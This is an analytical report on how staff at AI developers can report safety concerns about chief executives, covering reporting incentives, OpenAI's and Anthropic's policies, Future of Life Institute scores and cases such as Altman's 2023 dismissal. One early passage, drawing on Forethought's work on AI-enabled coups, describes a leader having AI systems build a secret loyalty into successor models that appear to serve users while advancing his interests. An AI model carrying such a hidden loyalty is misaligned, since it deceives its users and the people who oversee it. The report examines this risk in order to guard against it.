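# Internal reporting of safety concerns about leaders at AI developers

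## Why do concerns about leaders go unreported?

Internal reporting means raising a concern about wrongdoing or danger within the organisation where it arises, rather than with a regulator, a court or the press. An internal channel is any route for doing this, such as a manager, a compliance team (the staff who check that a company follows the law and its own rules), a hotline or a board committee. A concern about a leader is a report that a senior executive or director has caused, hidden or ignored a safety problem, or is misusing power over AI systems. Most internal channels pass concerns up to senior people who can act on them, which creates a difficulty when the concern is about those people.

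Suppose an engineer at an AI developer learns that the chief executive has ordered the release of a new model despite a failed safety test. She can tell her manager, whose career depends on the chief executive; the compliance team, whose budget the chief executive approves; or the board, which hears about the company mainly from the chief executive. Telling any of them could put her job, her shares and her standing with colleagues at risk, so she may say nothing.

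### Three kinds of concern

The engineer may have found any of three different problems. The first is misconduct or concealment, such as the chief executive hiding the failed test from the board, or breaking a written safety commitment and covering it up. An investigator can look into this in the usual way, by comparing what people said with the documents.

The chief executive may also have read the result, thought the test was poor, and decided in good faith to release the model. That decision may be dangerous even if nobody has lied and perhaps nobody has broken a rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal, so an engineer in this position often has no violation to report. An investigator who looks only for misconduct would correctly close the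 case, and the model would still be released. The engineer needs a competent second opinion from someone with the power to delay the release.

A leader may also be trying to gain control of AI systems that nobody else can check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of why this matters. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that obstacle. Inside a company, a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, citing productivity or legal liability. He could also have AI systems build a secret loyalty to him into their successors. Those successors would appear to serve their users while advancing his interests.

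This analysis describes hypothetical scenarios, and Forethought wrote that all of it depended on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. Forethought judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would very probably notice. If AI systems come to do that work, there may be no employee left who could notice and report it. A channel for reporting this kind of concern therefore has to work while people still do enough of the development to see what is going on.

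The engineer will often not know which of the three situations she is looking at. She knows that the test failed and that the release is going ahead, but she cannot see whether the chief executive told the board.

### Why leaders are the hard case

Many people don't report misconduct even when no leader is involved. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives results from more than 2,800 US employees. In 2023, 64% of those who had seen misconduct reported it, down from 71% in 2020 and 75% in 2017. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), covering employees at 98 companies in 58 countries, found that half stay silent. These figures cover all kinds of misconduct, including minor ones such as padded expenses.

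A chief executive has leverage that an ordinary wrongdoer lacks. He influences promotions, references and equity, and equity can make up much of a researcher's wealth. The people who would normally investigate a complaint (the general counsel and the heads of human resources and compliance) usually answer to him. He also shapes what the board reads and when, so even an honest board may begin from his version of events.

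People near the top of an organization also withhold concerns, despite having more power. In the survey for EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had withheld a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees, and 65% of board members had felt under pressure not to report, compared with 50% of employees. Some of the gap may be because directors see more misconduct and so have more concerns to withhold. Even so, these answers make it doubtful that directors will reliably raise concerns that engineers are afraid to raise.

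### A rule for deciding whether to report

A simple rule captures much of the engineer's problem. She reports when

p × B > r × L

where p is the chance that her report fixes the problem, B is what the fix is worth to her, r is the chance that the company identifies and punishes her, and L is what she would then lose. The rule is a crude version of what the management scholars Ethan Burris and Jim Detert call "voice calculus", a term that Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023) explains as weighing the likely success and benefits of speaking up against the risks.

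Let B be $1 million and L be $2 million. Both figures are invented, but a loss of that size is plausible. One OpenAI researcher put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

| p | r | p × B | r × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | $100,000 | $600,000 | silent |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | $100,000 | $300,000 | silent |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | $400,000 | $600,000 | silent |
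| 0.4 | 0.1 | $400,000 | $200,000 | reports |

She reports when p/r, the chance of success divided by the risk of punishment, is greater than L/B, which is 2 in this example. Her p/r starts at one third, so it has to rise more than sixfold before she reports. Neither halving the risk of punishment nor quadrupling the chance of success is enough on its own. A company that works only on r would have to reduce it to below 0.05.

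When the report is about a leader, the terms tend to shift in favor of silence. The chance of a fix falls because the accused can influence who handles the report. The chance of punishment rises, partly because so few people may have known about the order that even an unsigned report points to its author. The engineer's loss, L, grows with the power of the person she has accused. She bears all of L herself, while B covers only what the fix is worth to her, even though a dangerous release might harm a great many people. Silence can therefore be sensible for her even when it is very bad for everyone else.

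The rule leaves out motives such as duty and loyalty. Many people feel a duty to speak whatever the odds, which can be represented by adding a sum D to the left-hand side. At the original odds, the engineer then reports if staying silent would trouble her more than losing $500,000 would. Beri and Baker (2026) suggest in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that D is often large. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020, and found an apparently moral motive in at least 87% of them. But their sample contains only people who reported, most of them famous. It shows that people who report usually have a conscience, but it doesn't show how often people with a conscience report. Loyalty discourages reporting, whether it is to the company's mission, to an admired leader, or to colleagues whose shares would also lose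 value.

### What employees say about their silence

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) conducted the founding interview study, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes for 25 to 45 minutes each, and asked about times they had felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them. Thirty-four recalled one. The most common topic was the competence or performance of a colleague or superior, mentioned by 37.5%; 20% mentioned ethics or fairness.

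The interviewees gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

| Reason for silence | Share |
|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |

The order of the rows deserves little weight, because adjacent rows among the first four differ by only one person in a sample of 40. The finding that people feared ordinary harms seems more robust. They worried less about a dramatic dismissal than about a slow loss of trust, after which colleagues stop sharing information and the job becomes impossible to do well. Of the 34, 26 also said that co-workers knew about the issue and were uneasy about raising it. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken describe the same situation at the top of a company, where the chief executive,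 like the emperor in the story, has no clothes and employees say so only behind closed doors.

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to stay silent with an expected-utility calculation, much like the rule above. They say the comparison is imperfect because frightened people recall frightening examples, and so may overestimate the danger. People who feel a duty to speak up can still stay silent. One man in financial services watched his firm push out a co-worker and felt morally bound to act, but said that "in the end, I did nothing".

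People may often stay silent without weighing the consequences. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies of people's unspoken beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. They began with interviews at a large corporation. Edmondson writes in *The importance of psychological safety* (HR Magazine) that they interviewed more than 230 employees from every level of a multinational technology company. They then used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and in two further studies they developed questionnaire measures for five of them. Those measures helped predict silence beyond what existing explanations could.

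Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship* (2017) summarises the five beliefs:

- a boss will take criticism of a project personally if he identifies with it;
- one needs solid data or a solution before speaking;
- one should not go over the boss's head;
- one should not embarrass the boss in public;
- speaking up damages a career.

According to the same summary, many participants had never had an experience that supported these beliefs, and some had bosses who encouraged them to speak up.

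All five apply especially strongly to the engineer. The release is the chief executive's own project. A single failed test is rarely solid proof of danger, and she may have no fix to offer. Only the board is above the chief executive, so any effective report bypasses him, and a report to the full board embarrasses him in front of the people who can dismiss him. She might stay silent without ever estimating r. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that people may experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" and not as fear. If that is right, a stronger promise of protection will not persuade some of the people who stay silent, because they never start to feel threatened.

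### Fear and futility

Fear and futility both keep people silent, but they affect different terms in the rule. Fear involves r and L, while futility, the belief that nothing will happen, is a low p. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents had withheld ideas or information about problems because it seemed futile, and 20% because they feared the consequences, according to an article quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015). At a multinational company mentioned in the same article, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor.

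These surveys asked mostly about everyday problems and suggestions. Fear very likely matters more when the concern is an accusation against a chief executive. In Beri and Baker's cases, where the stakes were much higher, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in between 40% and 80% of cases, a range too wide to show which was more common. The fear was reasonable, since between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, although a sample of well-known cases probably overstates the rate for people who report concerns in general.

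A promise not to retaliate, even one that staff believe, is not enough to get concerns reported at an AI developer. Staff also need to see that reports lead to action. This is hard to show because a successful report may leave no public trace, whereas everyone notices when a colleague who complained has gone.

### Anonymity, confidentiality and three tests

Companies usually try to lower r by protecting the reporter's identity, through either anonymous or confidential reporting. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who wrote it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows and promises not to reveal the name. Confidentiality therefore depends on the recipient's independence, and when the report is about a leader, a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive may come under pressure to reveal the name. Anonymity does not depend on that promise, but it can lower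 p as well as r, since an investigator may have no way to ask the reporter a follow-up question.

One test of whether a channel works for concerns about leaders is uptake, the share of people with a concern who report it through that channel. A count of reports does not give this share because it leaves out the people who stayed silent. The share is hard to find for AI developers. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports employees in the industry, surveys their staff, but it uses the answers for its own strategy and for research and does not compare companies.

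Gaming means using or running a reporting system for a purpose other than finding problems. Someone may file a report to damage a rival, a manager may steer complaints elsewhere to keep the recorded number low, and an accused executive may use an inquiry to find out who has been talking.

Protection is the extent to which people who report concerns escape retaliation, meaning any harm done to them because they raised a concern, from dismissal to quiet exclusion. Subtle retaliation is difficult to measure. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of 138 pairs of co-workers in Belgium, in which employees whose colleagues saw them as resisting their supervisor constructively were more likely to describe that supervisor as abusive, with examples such as ridicule, rudeness and the silent treatment. The resistance could have led to the abuse, but an abusive supervisor also gives people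 more to resist. Such treatment also leaves very little evidence that an employee could later show a board or a court.

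## Where does a report about the chief executive go at an AI developer?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their internal reporting channels than other AI developers do, but neither OpenAI's reporting policy nor Anthropic's main safety policy sets out a route for a report about the chief executive. At both companies, such a report would normally go first to people who work for him. Whether it then reaches the board depends on rules that differ between the two companies, and partly on how the report is worded.

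### OpenAI's procedure for misconduct

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns and handles them differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. It includes intentional violations of OpenAI's rules on developing, testing or using AI safely. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, gaps in the launch process, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks from its models.

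A breach of the Preparedness Framework is therefore a safety concern, but it may also be misconduct if it was intentional. The engineer from the opening example would struggle to classify her report because she doesn't know what the chief executive intended.

Staff can take misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal department, a security investigations team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. OpenAI then follows these steps:

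1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives the case to an investigating team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security.
3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and judges whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with partners such as human resources, then takes them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
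5. OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances.
6. For some kinds of concern, such as harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes and ask about retaliation.

Several of these steps are hard to apply to a chief executive. Every investigating team works under him, so a strict check for conflicts would rule out all of them, and OpenAI names no substitute. The only "appropriate manager" for a chief executive is the board, but OpenAI does not state this. It says it "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, but does not say who decides.

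OpenAI described a stronger system in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. According to those answers, staff can report to a board member or board committee, and the people who handle reports can investigate senior management on their own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. If this is accurate, OpenAI could pass a complaint about its chief executive to an outside law firm. But an engineer deciding whether to report will probably read the policy rather than the survey answers, and the policy's list of recipients includes no board member.

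### OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns during ordinary research, product development and launch discussions because, it says, "evaluating, discussing and resolving such concerns can be a high context endeavor". Anyone who feels uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs.

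Compliance then reviews the concern with subject matter experts. They ask whether the right people have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If they conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision and the right people are involved, the matter can end there. Otherwise they can escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that advises on the risks of new models) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. So Compliance, working with the experts, decides whether any director hears about the problem.

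OpenAI adds that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". The two-day and 30-day deadlines apply only to the misconduct procedure. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. OpenAI times its check for retaliation from the close of an investigation, so the check has no starting date for a safety concern. Its general ban on retaliation still applies.

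The argument about technical context has some merit. A compliance officer cannot tell whether a test failed because the model is dangerous or because the test was badly designed, while two engineers who know the system might work it out in an afternoon. Treating every disagreement as an accusation would also make people defensive. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and tells them that not every concern will be resolved to their satisfaction.

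The review examines how the decision was made, which is a problem if the chief executive read the test result and ordered the release anyway. The right person would have decided with sufficient information, so Compliance could correctly close the report without addressing the danger. The board committee might be able to give the engineer the second opinion she needs, but only if Compliance escalates the report.

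The need for context also doesn't determine who should receive the report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting staff can consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, and a board committee could borrow or hire experts in the same way.

The policy is better on anonymity. OpenAI writes that it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous report, and that it can ask the reporter follow-up questions through the Integrity Line, which removes one of the usual drawbacks of anonymous reporting. OpenAI also counts subtle mistreatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone, as retaliation. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This exclusion is reasonable, since otherwise filing a report would shield the reporter from any criticism, but it also gives a hostile manager a ready explanation for a bad review.

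### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its rules for reporting in December 2025, after preparations that Transformer covered in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The rules apply to suspected noncompliance with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI noted this limit in the title of *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy, which it has not published, covers violations of law and of company policies and standards.

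In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised version of its reporting policy with more reporting channels. The policy lets employees ask informally about possible violations, which is a smaller step than an accusation for an engineer who isn't sure what she has seen. Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential violations of its safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute gave the reporting policy full marks both for using a channel run by an outside provider and for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter.

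Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) contains the commitments behind this channel. It makes a member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions and also receives reports that the company has broken the policy, so he or she may receive a complaint about a decision he or she approved.

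Anthropic has partly dealt with this conflict. Staff must have more than one choice of recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. There is no matching rule for the chief executive. An executive who does not report to the officer may well report to the chief executive, and the wording even allows that executive to be the chief executive.

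Anthropic has firmer rules than OpenAI on what the board must be told. It commits to updating the board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, substantiated or not, and to notifying the board promptly if it finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. If Anthropic follows this policy, a junior investigator cannot keep a report from the board simply by closing it. But the policy doesn't specify who writes the quarterly update or how much detail it must contain, so a one-line entry could satisfy it.

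*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the company's stock market launch to 19 November 2026, four months after version 3.4. Anthropic may have changed how its board receives complaints since then.

### What counts as a breach at Anthropic

The anonymous channel is for breaches of the scaling policy, so its usefulness depends on what the policy forbids. The 2024 version retained Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so an engineer who saw a release without them could report a breach. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now says it cannot commit unilaterally to the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued.

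Under the current version, company experts write a Risk Report on Anthropic's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on what to deploy. They need the board's explicit approval only when a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risks from other developers' systems. In that case they also need approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors.

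An open decision by the chief executive and the officer to release a model despite a failed test may therefore comply with the policy. Hiding the test would not comply, because a Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers. The anonymous channel is much better suited to reports of concealment than to reports of bad judgment. The chief executive can also influence what the policy allows, since he and the officer propose changes to it and the board approves them.

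A dissenting engineer at Anthropic can also reach the board through the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic asks staff for feedback on each draft, and after approving the report, the chief executive and the officer must share that feedback with the board and the trust. The company also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so many people could notice a missing test. This route handles honest disagreement better than the anonymous channel does. However, the board normally reads the feedback after the decision, the accused chief executive helps deliver it, and a release can happen between two reports.

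For the third kind of concern, a leader who is trying to gain control of AI systems, Anthropic relies more on monitoring than on reporting. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders and for training data that conflicts with its published constitution for its models. Such a search might find an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty even if no employee dared to report it. Anthropic also recommends that developers restrict every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate research, but it presents this as an industry standard, not as its own commitment. Someone independent of the chief executive would still need to read the alerts, and the policy doesn't say who would.

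### Following the failed test through both companies

Suppose the engineer reports the release order. The table is based on the assumption that every employee ultimately answers to the chief executive, because neither company has published an exemption for the people who handle reports.

| Stage | OpenAI, as a safety concern | Anthropic, as a breach of the scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Compliance (answers to him) | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive (both answer to him) |
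| Who assesses it | Compliance and subject matter experts (answer to him) | Investigators whom the policy does not name (probably answer to him) |
| Who decides whether directors hear of it | Compliance, with the experts (answer to him) | Nobody for the quarterly update, which is compulsory; the investigators for anything faster |
| When directors hear of it | No set time, and possibly never | Within about three months, or promptly if investigators substantiate a material safety risk |

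At OpenAI, the report can pass through every required stage without reaching anyone independent of the chief executive. At Anthropic, it should reach the board, but perhaps too late. If the chief executive has ordered a release that is two weeks away, a quarterly update will probably arrive after the model is in use. Prompt notice to the board depends on a finding by people who work for the chief executive.

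Both companies have done more to lower the risk of punishment (r in the previous section's rule) than to raise the chance of a fix (p). An anonymous line with two-way messages lowers the risk, but it protects the reporter less when only five people knew about the failed test. Raising the chance of a fix would require getting the report to someone who can stop the release in time.

The engineer could improve her chances by reporting the problem as misconduct. At OpenAI, an allegation that the chief executive intentionally broke a safety policy would count as misconduct, so it would bring an investigation, a 30-day update and perhaps notice to the Audit Committee. To make it, she needs only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred. This gives an engineer who only wants somebody to look at the test again an odd incentive to accuse the chief executive of wrongdoing.

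At Anthropic, she should mention the Responsible Scaling Officer in her report. If the officer approved the release along with the chief executive, the report also concerns the officer's conduct, and a board member must receive it. If the chief executive acted alone and kept the result from the officer, that rule does not apply. The written rules then give her less basis for taking the report to a director, although the officer may support her.

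OpenAI and Anthropic both leave employees the option of raising concerns outside the company. OpenAI tells staff they may report to a public authority at any time without informing the company, and names the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

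### What the other developers disclose

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and bans retaliation. In the survey that the Future of Life Institute published in late 2025, Google said that staff can report to a board member or a board committee. It also described the timetable most favorable to reporters of any company in the survey, with acknowledgment within seven days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. Staff can escalate internally and to regulators if Google misses a deadline. Google reported no changes in 2026.

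Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind belongs to a larger company. Its chief executive has superiors at Alphabet, Google's parent, so a complaint about him can go up the chain of command. A complaint about Alphabet's chief executive raises the same problem as at any other company. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

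Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal and summarizes it in a public code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing another procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks, with confidential and anonymous options. All these reports would eventually go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This seems poorly suited to concerns about leaders, because the executive in charge of AI would receive every report, including those about his own decisions. Meta could still add an exception before it finishes the procedure.

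xAI has published no policy. In the late 2025 survey, xAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute named the legal department, human resources, managers and public authorities as recipients, but no director. xAI set no timetable and did not list any specific form of retaliation that it forbids. It did answer that its reporting staff could investigate senior management without approval, which was also the answer from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When four companies with such different arrangements choose the same answer, it probably tells an employee little about what would happen to her report.

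The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblower policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. The French developer Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy.

### How the Future of Life Institute scores the policies

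The institute rates each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, in five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It took most items from international standards, including the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive. It bases its ratings on public documents and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. It gives 0 where it has no information, so a zero can mean that a company has no such channel or that it has not disclosed one.

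The most important item here is a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. The table compares the 2026 scores with the Future of Life Institute's scores from its Winter 2025 edition, and adds the 2026 score for having a provably independent recipient.

| Company | Separate channel, Winter 2025 | Separate channel, Summer 2026 | Independent recipient, Summer 2026 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
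|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Google | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The scores for OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to reconcile with their policies. OpenAI has the maximum of 10, presumably because of its survey answer, although its policy names no director as a recipient. Anthropic has 0, although a board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. That rule doesn't cover the chief executive, so a low score is fair, but zero seems too low. The date of the evidence is unlikely to explain the zero, since Anthropic lists no change to its reporting rules among the July revisions.

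The scores on other items look unreliable too. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous communication, which OpenAI's policy expressly offers. It also gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google said it does this. The institute may have wanted proof beyond a survey answer. Single scores therefore deserve little weight, as does the difference between 5.4 and 5.7.

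The overall score is also a poor guide to whether staff can safely report a chief executive. The published totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta match a simple average of the five group averages. A separate channel for these reports is one of eight items in its group, so it makes up one fortieth of the total. If Anthropic created a perfect channel, its overall score would rise only from about 5.7 to 5.9.

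A panel of seven outside experts grades each company's governance and accountability, using these scores and evidence about the company's structure and how it has treated critics. In 2026, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

The institute's low scores are more informative where they agree with the documents. No company received any points for monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. OpenAI checks only once, after 30 to 45 days, so a manager who wants to punish someone could wait for the next annual review. Only Google received any points for letting people who report concerns appeal the outcome.

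### Usage figures

No AI developer appears to publish figures on how its reporting channels work in practice. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies 0 for measuring effectiveness, which would include outcomes, the share of anonymous reports, cases of retaliation and reporter satisfaction. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which rates six developers on openness and not on the quality of their reporting systems, found that none of them publishes outcomes.

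Figures on internal reports would not be hard to collect. The Future of Life Institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. California requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to people who use it, so they need to track cases. Anthropic must already compile its reports for the quarterly update to its board. It could publish the number of reports and how many concerned the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive. When there are few cases, though, even a count might help a leader work out who made a report.

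The institute also suggests an anonymized staff survey, which can include people who didn't report their concerns, and treats it as good practice if at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A survey about reporting leaders would need a narrower question, because someone willing to tell her manager about a faulty test may not be willing to tell anyone that the chief executive ignored it.

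## What happened when staff at AI developers challenged those in charge?

AI developers publish no figures on how their internal reporting channels perform, so the main evidence is a small number of disputes that became public. These are a skewed sample because they leave out concerns that a company settled quietly and cases in which it forced someone out and paid them to stay silent. The disputes show how a challenge to a leader can go wrong, but not how often it does.

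Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI. The company may treat dissenters worse than its competitors do, or reporters may have watched it more closely.

### The evidence against Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors, meaning they were not executives and had no close ties to them. Sutskever worked for Altman and also had a vote on whether to keep him as chief executive.

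The independent directors already had reasons to doubt what Altman told them about safety. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's (2025) biography of Altman, reports that he told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. After a long board meeting, an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway and revealed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman had not mentioned the test in the meeting.

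Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, which covers the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified by video at the trial that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

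In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, before the trial, Sutskever explained how he had passed on the evidence. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo with screenshots. He testified that most of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not tell Altman. In testimony quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

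On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They gave no details. Within days, more than 730 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever signed it. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

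Sutskever's report to the directors is the clearest case at an AI developer in which people who could remove a chief executive received a concern about him and acted on it. The report reached them because Sutskever had direct access to them and bypassed every manager and compliance officer. An ordinary engineer would not normally have had that access.

Secrecy protected the sources until the dismissal, but afterwards it seriously weakened the board's position, because the directors were asking staff to accept the removal of a popular leader without showing them why. Publishing the screenshots might have exposed Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Most of those who signed the staff letter had not seen any of the evidence, so we can infer little from it about the quality of that evidence. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a share sale that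 valued the company at about $86 billion.

Secrecy also meant that nobody properly checked the memo's claims. Sutskever testified that he had believed what Murati told him and had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. He later accepted that some of his knowledge was secondhand. An investigator could have interviewed those people, but each interview would have made Altman more likely to find out.

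The testimony needs to be read with some care. Musk owns a competing AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman, and OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Sutskever and Murati have also both founded AI companies. Toner has publicly said that Sutskever's deposition was false about her role in a call between the board and Anthropic about a possible merger. That dispute doesn't affect the memo. Sutskever confirmed under oath that it existed and who received it.

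OpenAI's later chair, Bret Taylor, has said a law firm's review found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. This fits the directors' explanation, which was about honesty. But a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety approvals also has a safety problem, even if it doesn't object to any particular product.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

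Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing the company's models or its most important research secrets. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what happened next.

Aschenbrenner first gave the memo to colleagues and some of OpenAI's leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to members of the board. He says that the leadership was unhappy he had gone to the board, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it.

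OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of just warning him again. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, and that they "did not lead to his separation".

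If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished him for sending the memo to its directors, the natural audience for a claim that management was neglecting security. A formal warning for writing to them would discourage others from doing the same. OpenAI's denial is about his dismissal and leaves open whether the company gave him the earlier warning, and why. To an engineer deciding whether to approach the board, the warning arguably matters more than the dismissal.

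OpenAI also has a reasonable case. Aschenbrenner had argued that the company guarded its secrets too loosely, and a company that took his advice would be stricter about what staff sent to outsiders. No outsider can judge whether dismissal was a normal penalty without seeing the document and the rules that applied to it.

### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. This made it harder for former staff to criticize the chief executive, even though he could no longer dismiss them or block their promotion. The agreement also prohibited signers from mentioning that it existed, so they couldn't warn staff who were still deciding whether to leave.

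Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, told the *New York Times* that he had urged Altman to put more effort into safety, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected this to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, which he said was most of his family's wealth. In terms of the rule from the first section, OpenAI had kept L, the reporter's loss, high after the job ended.

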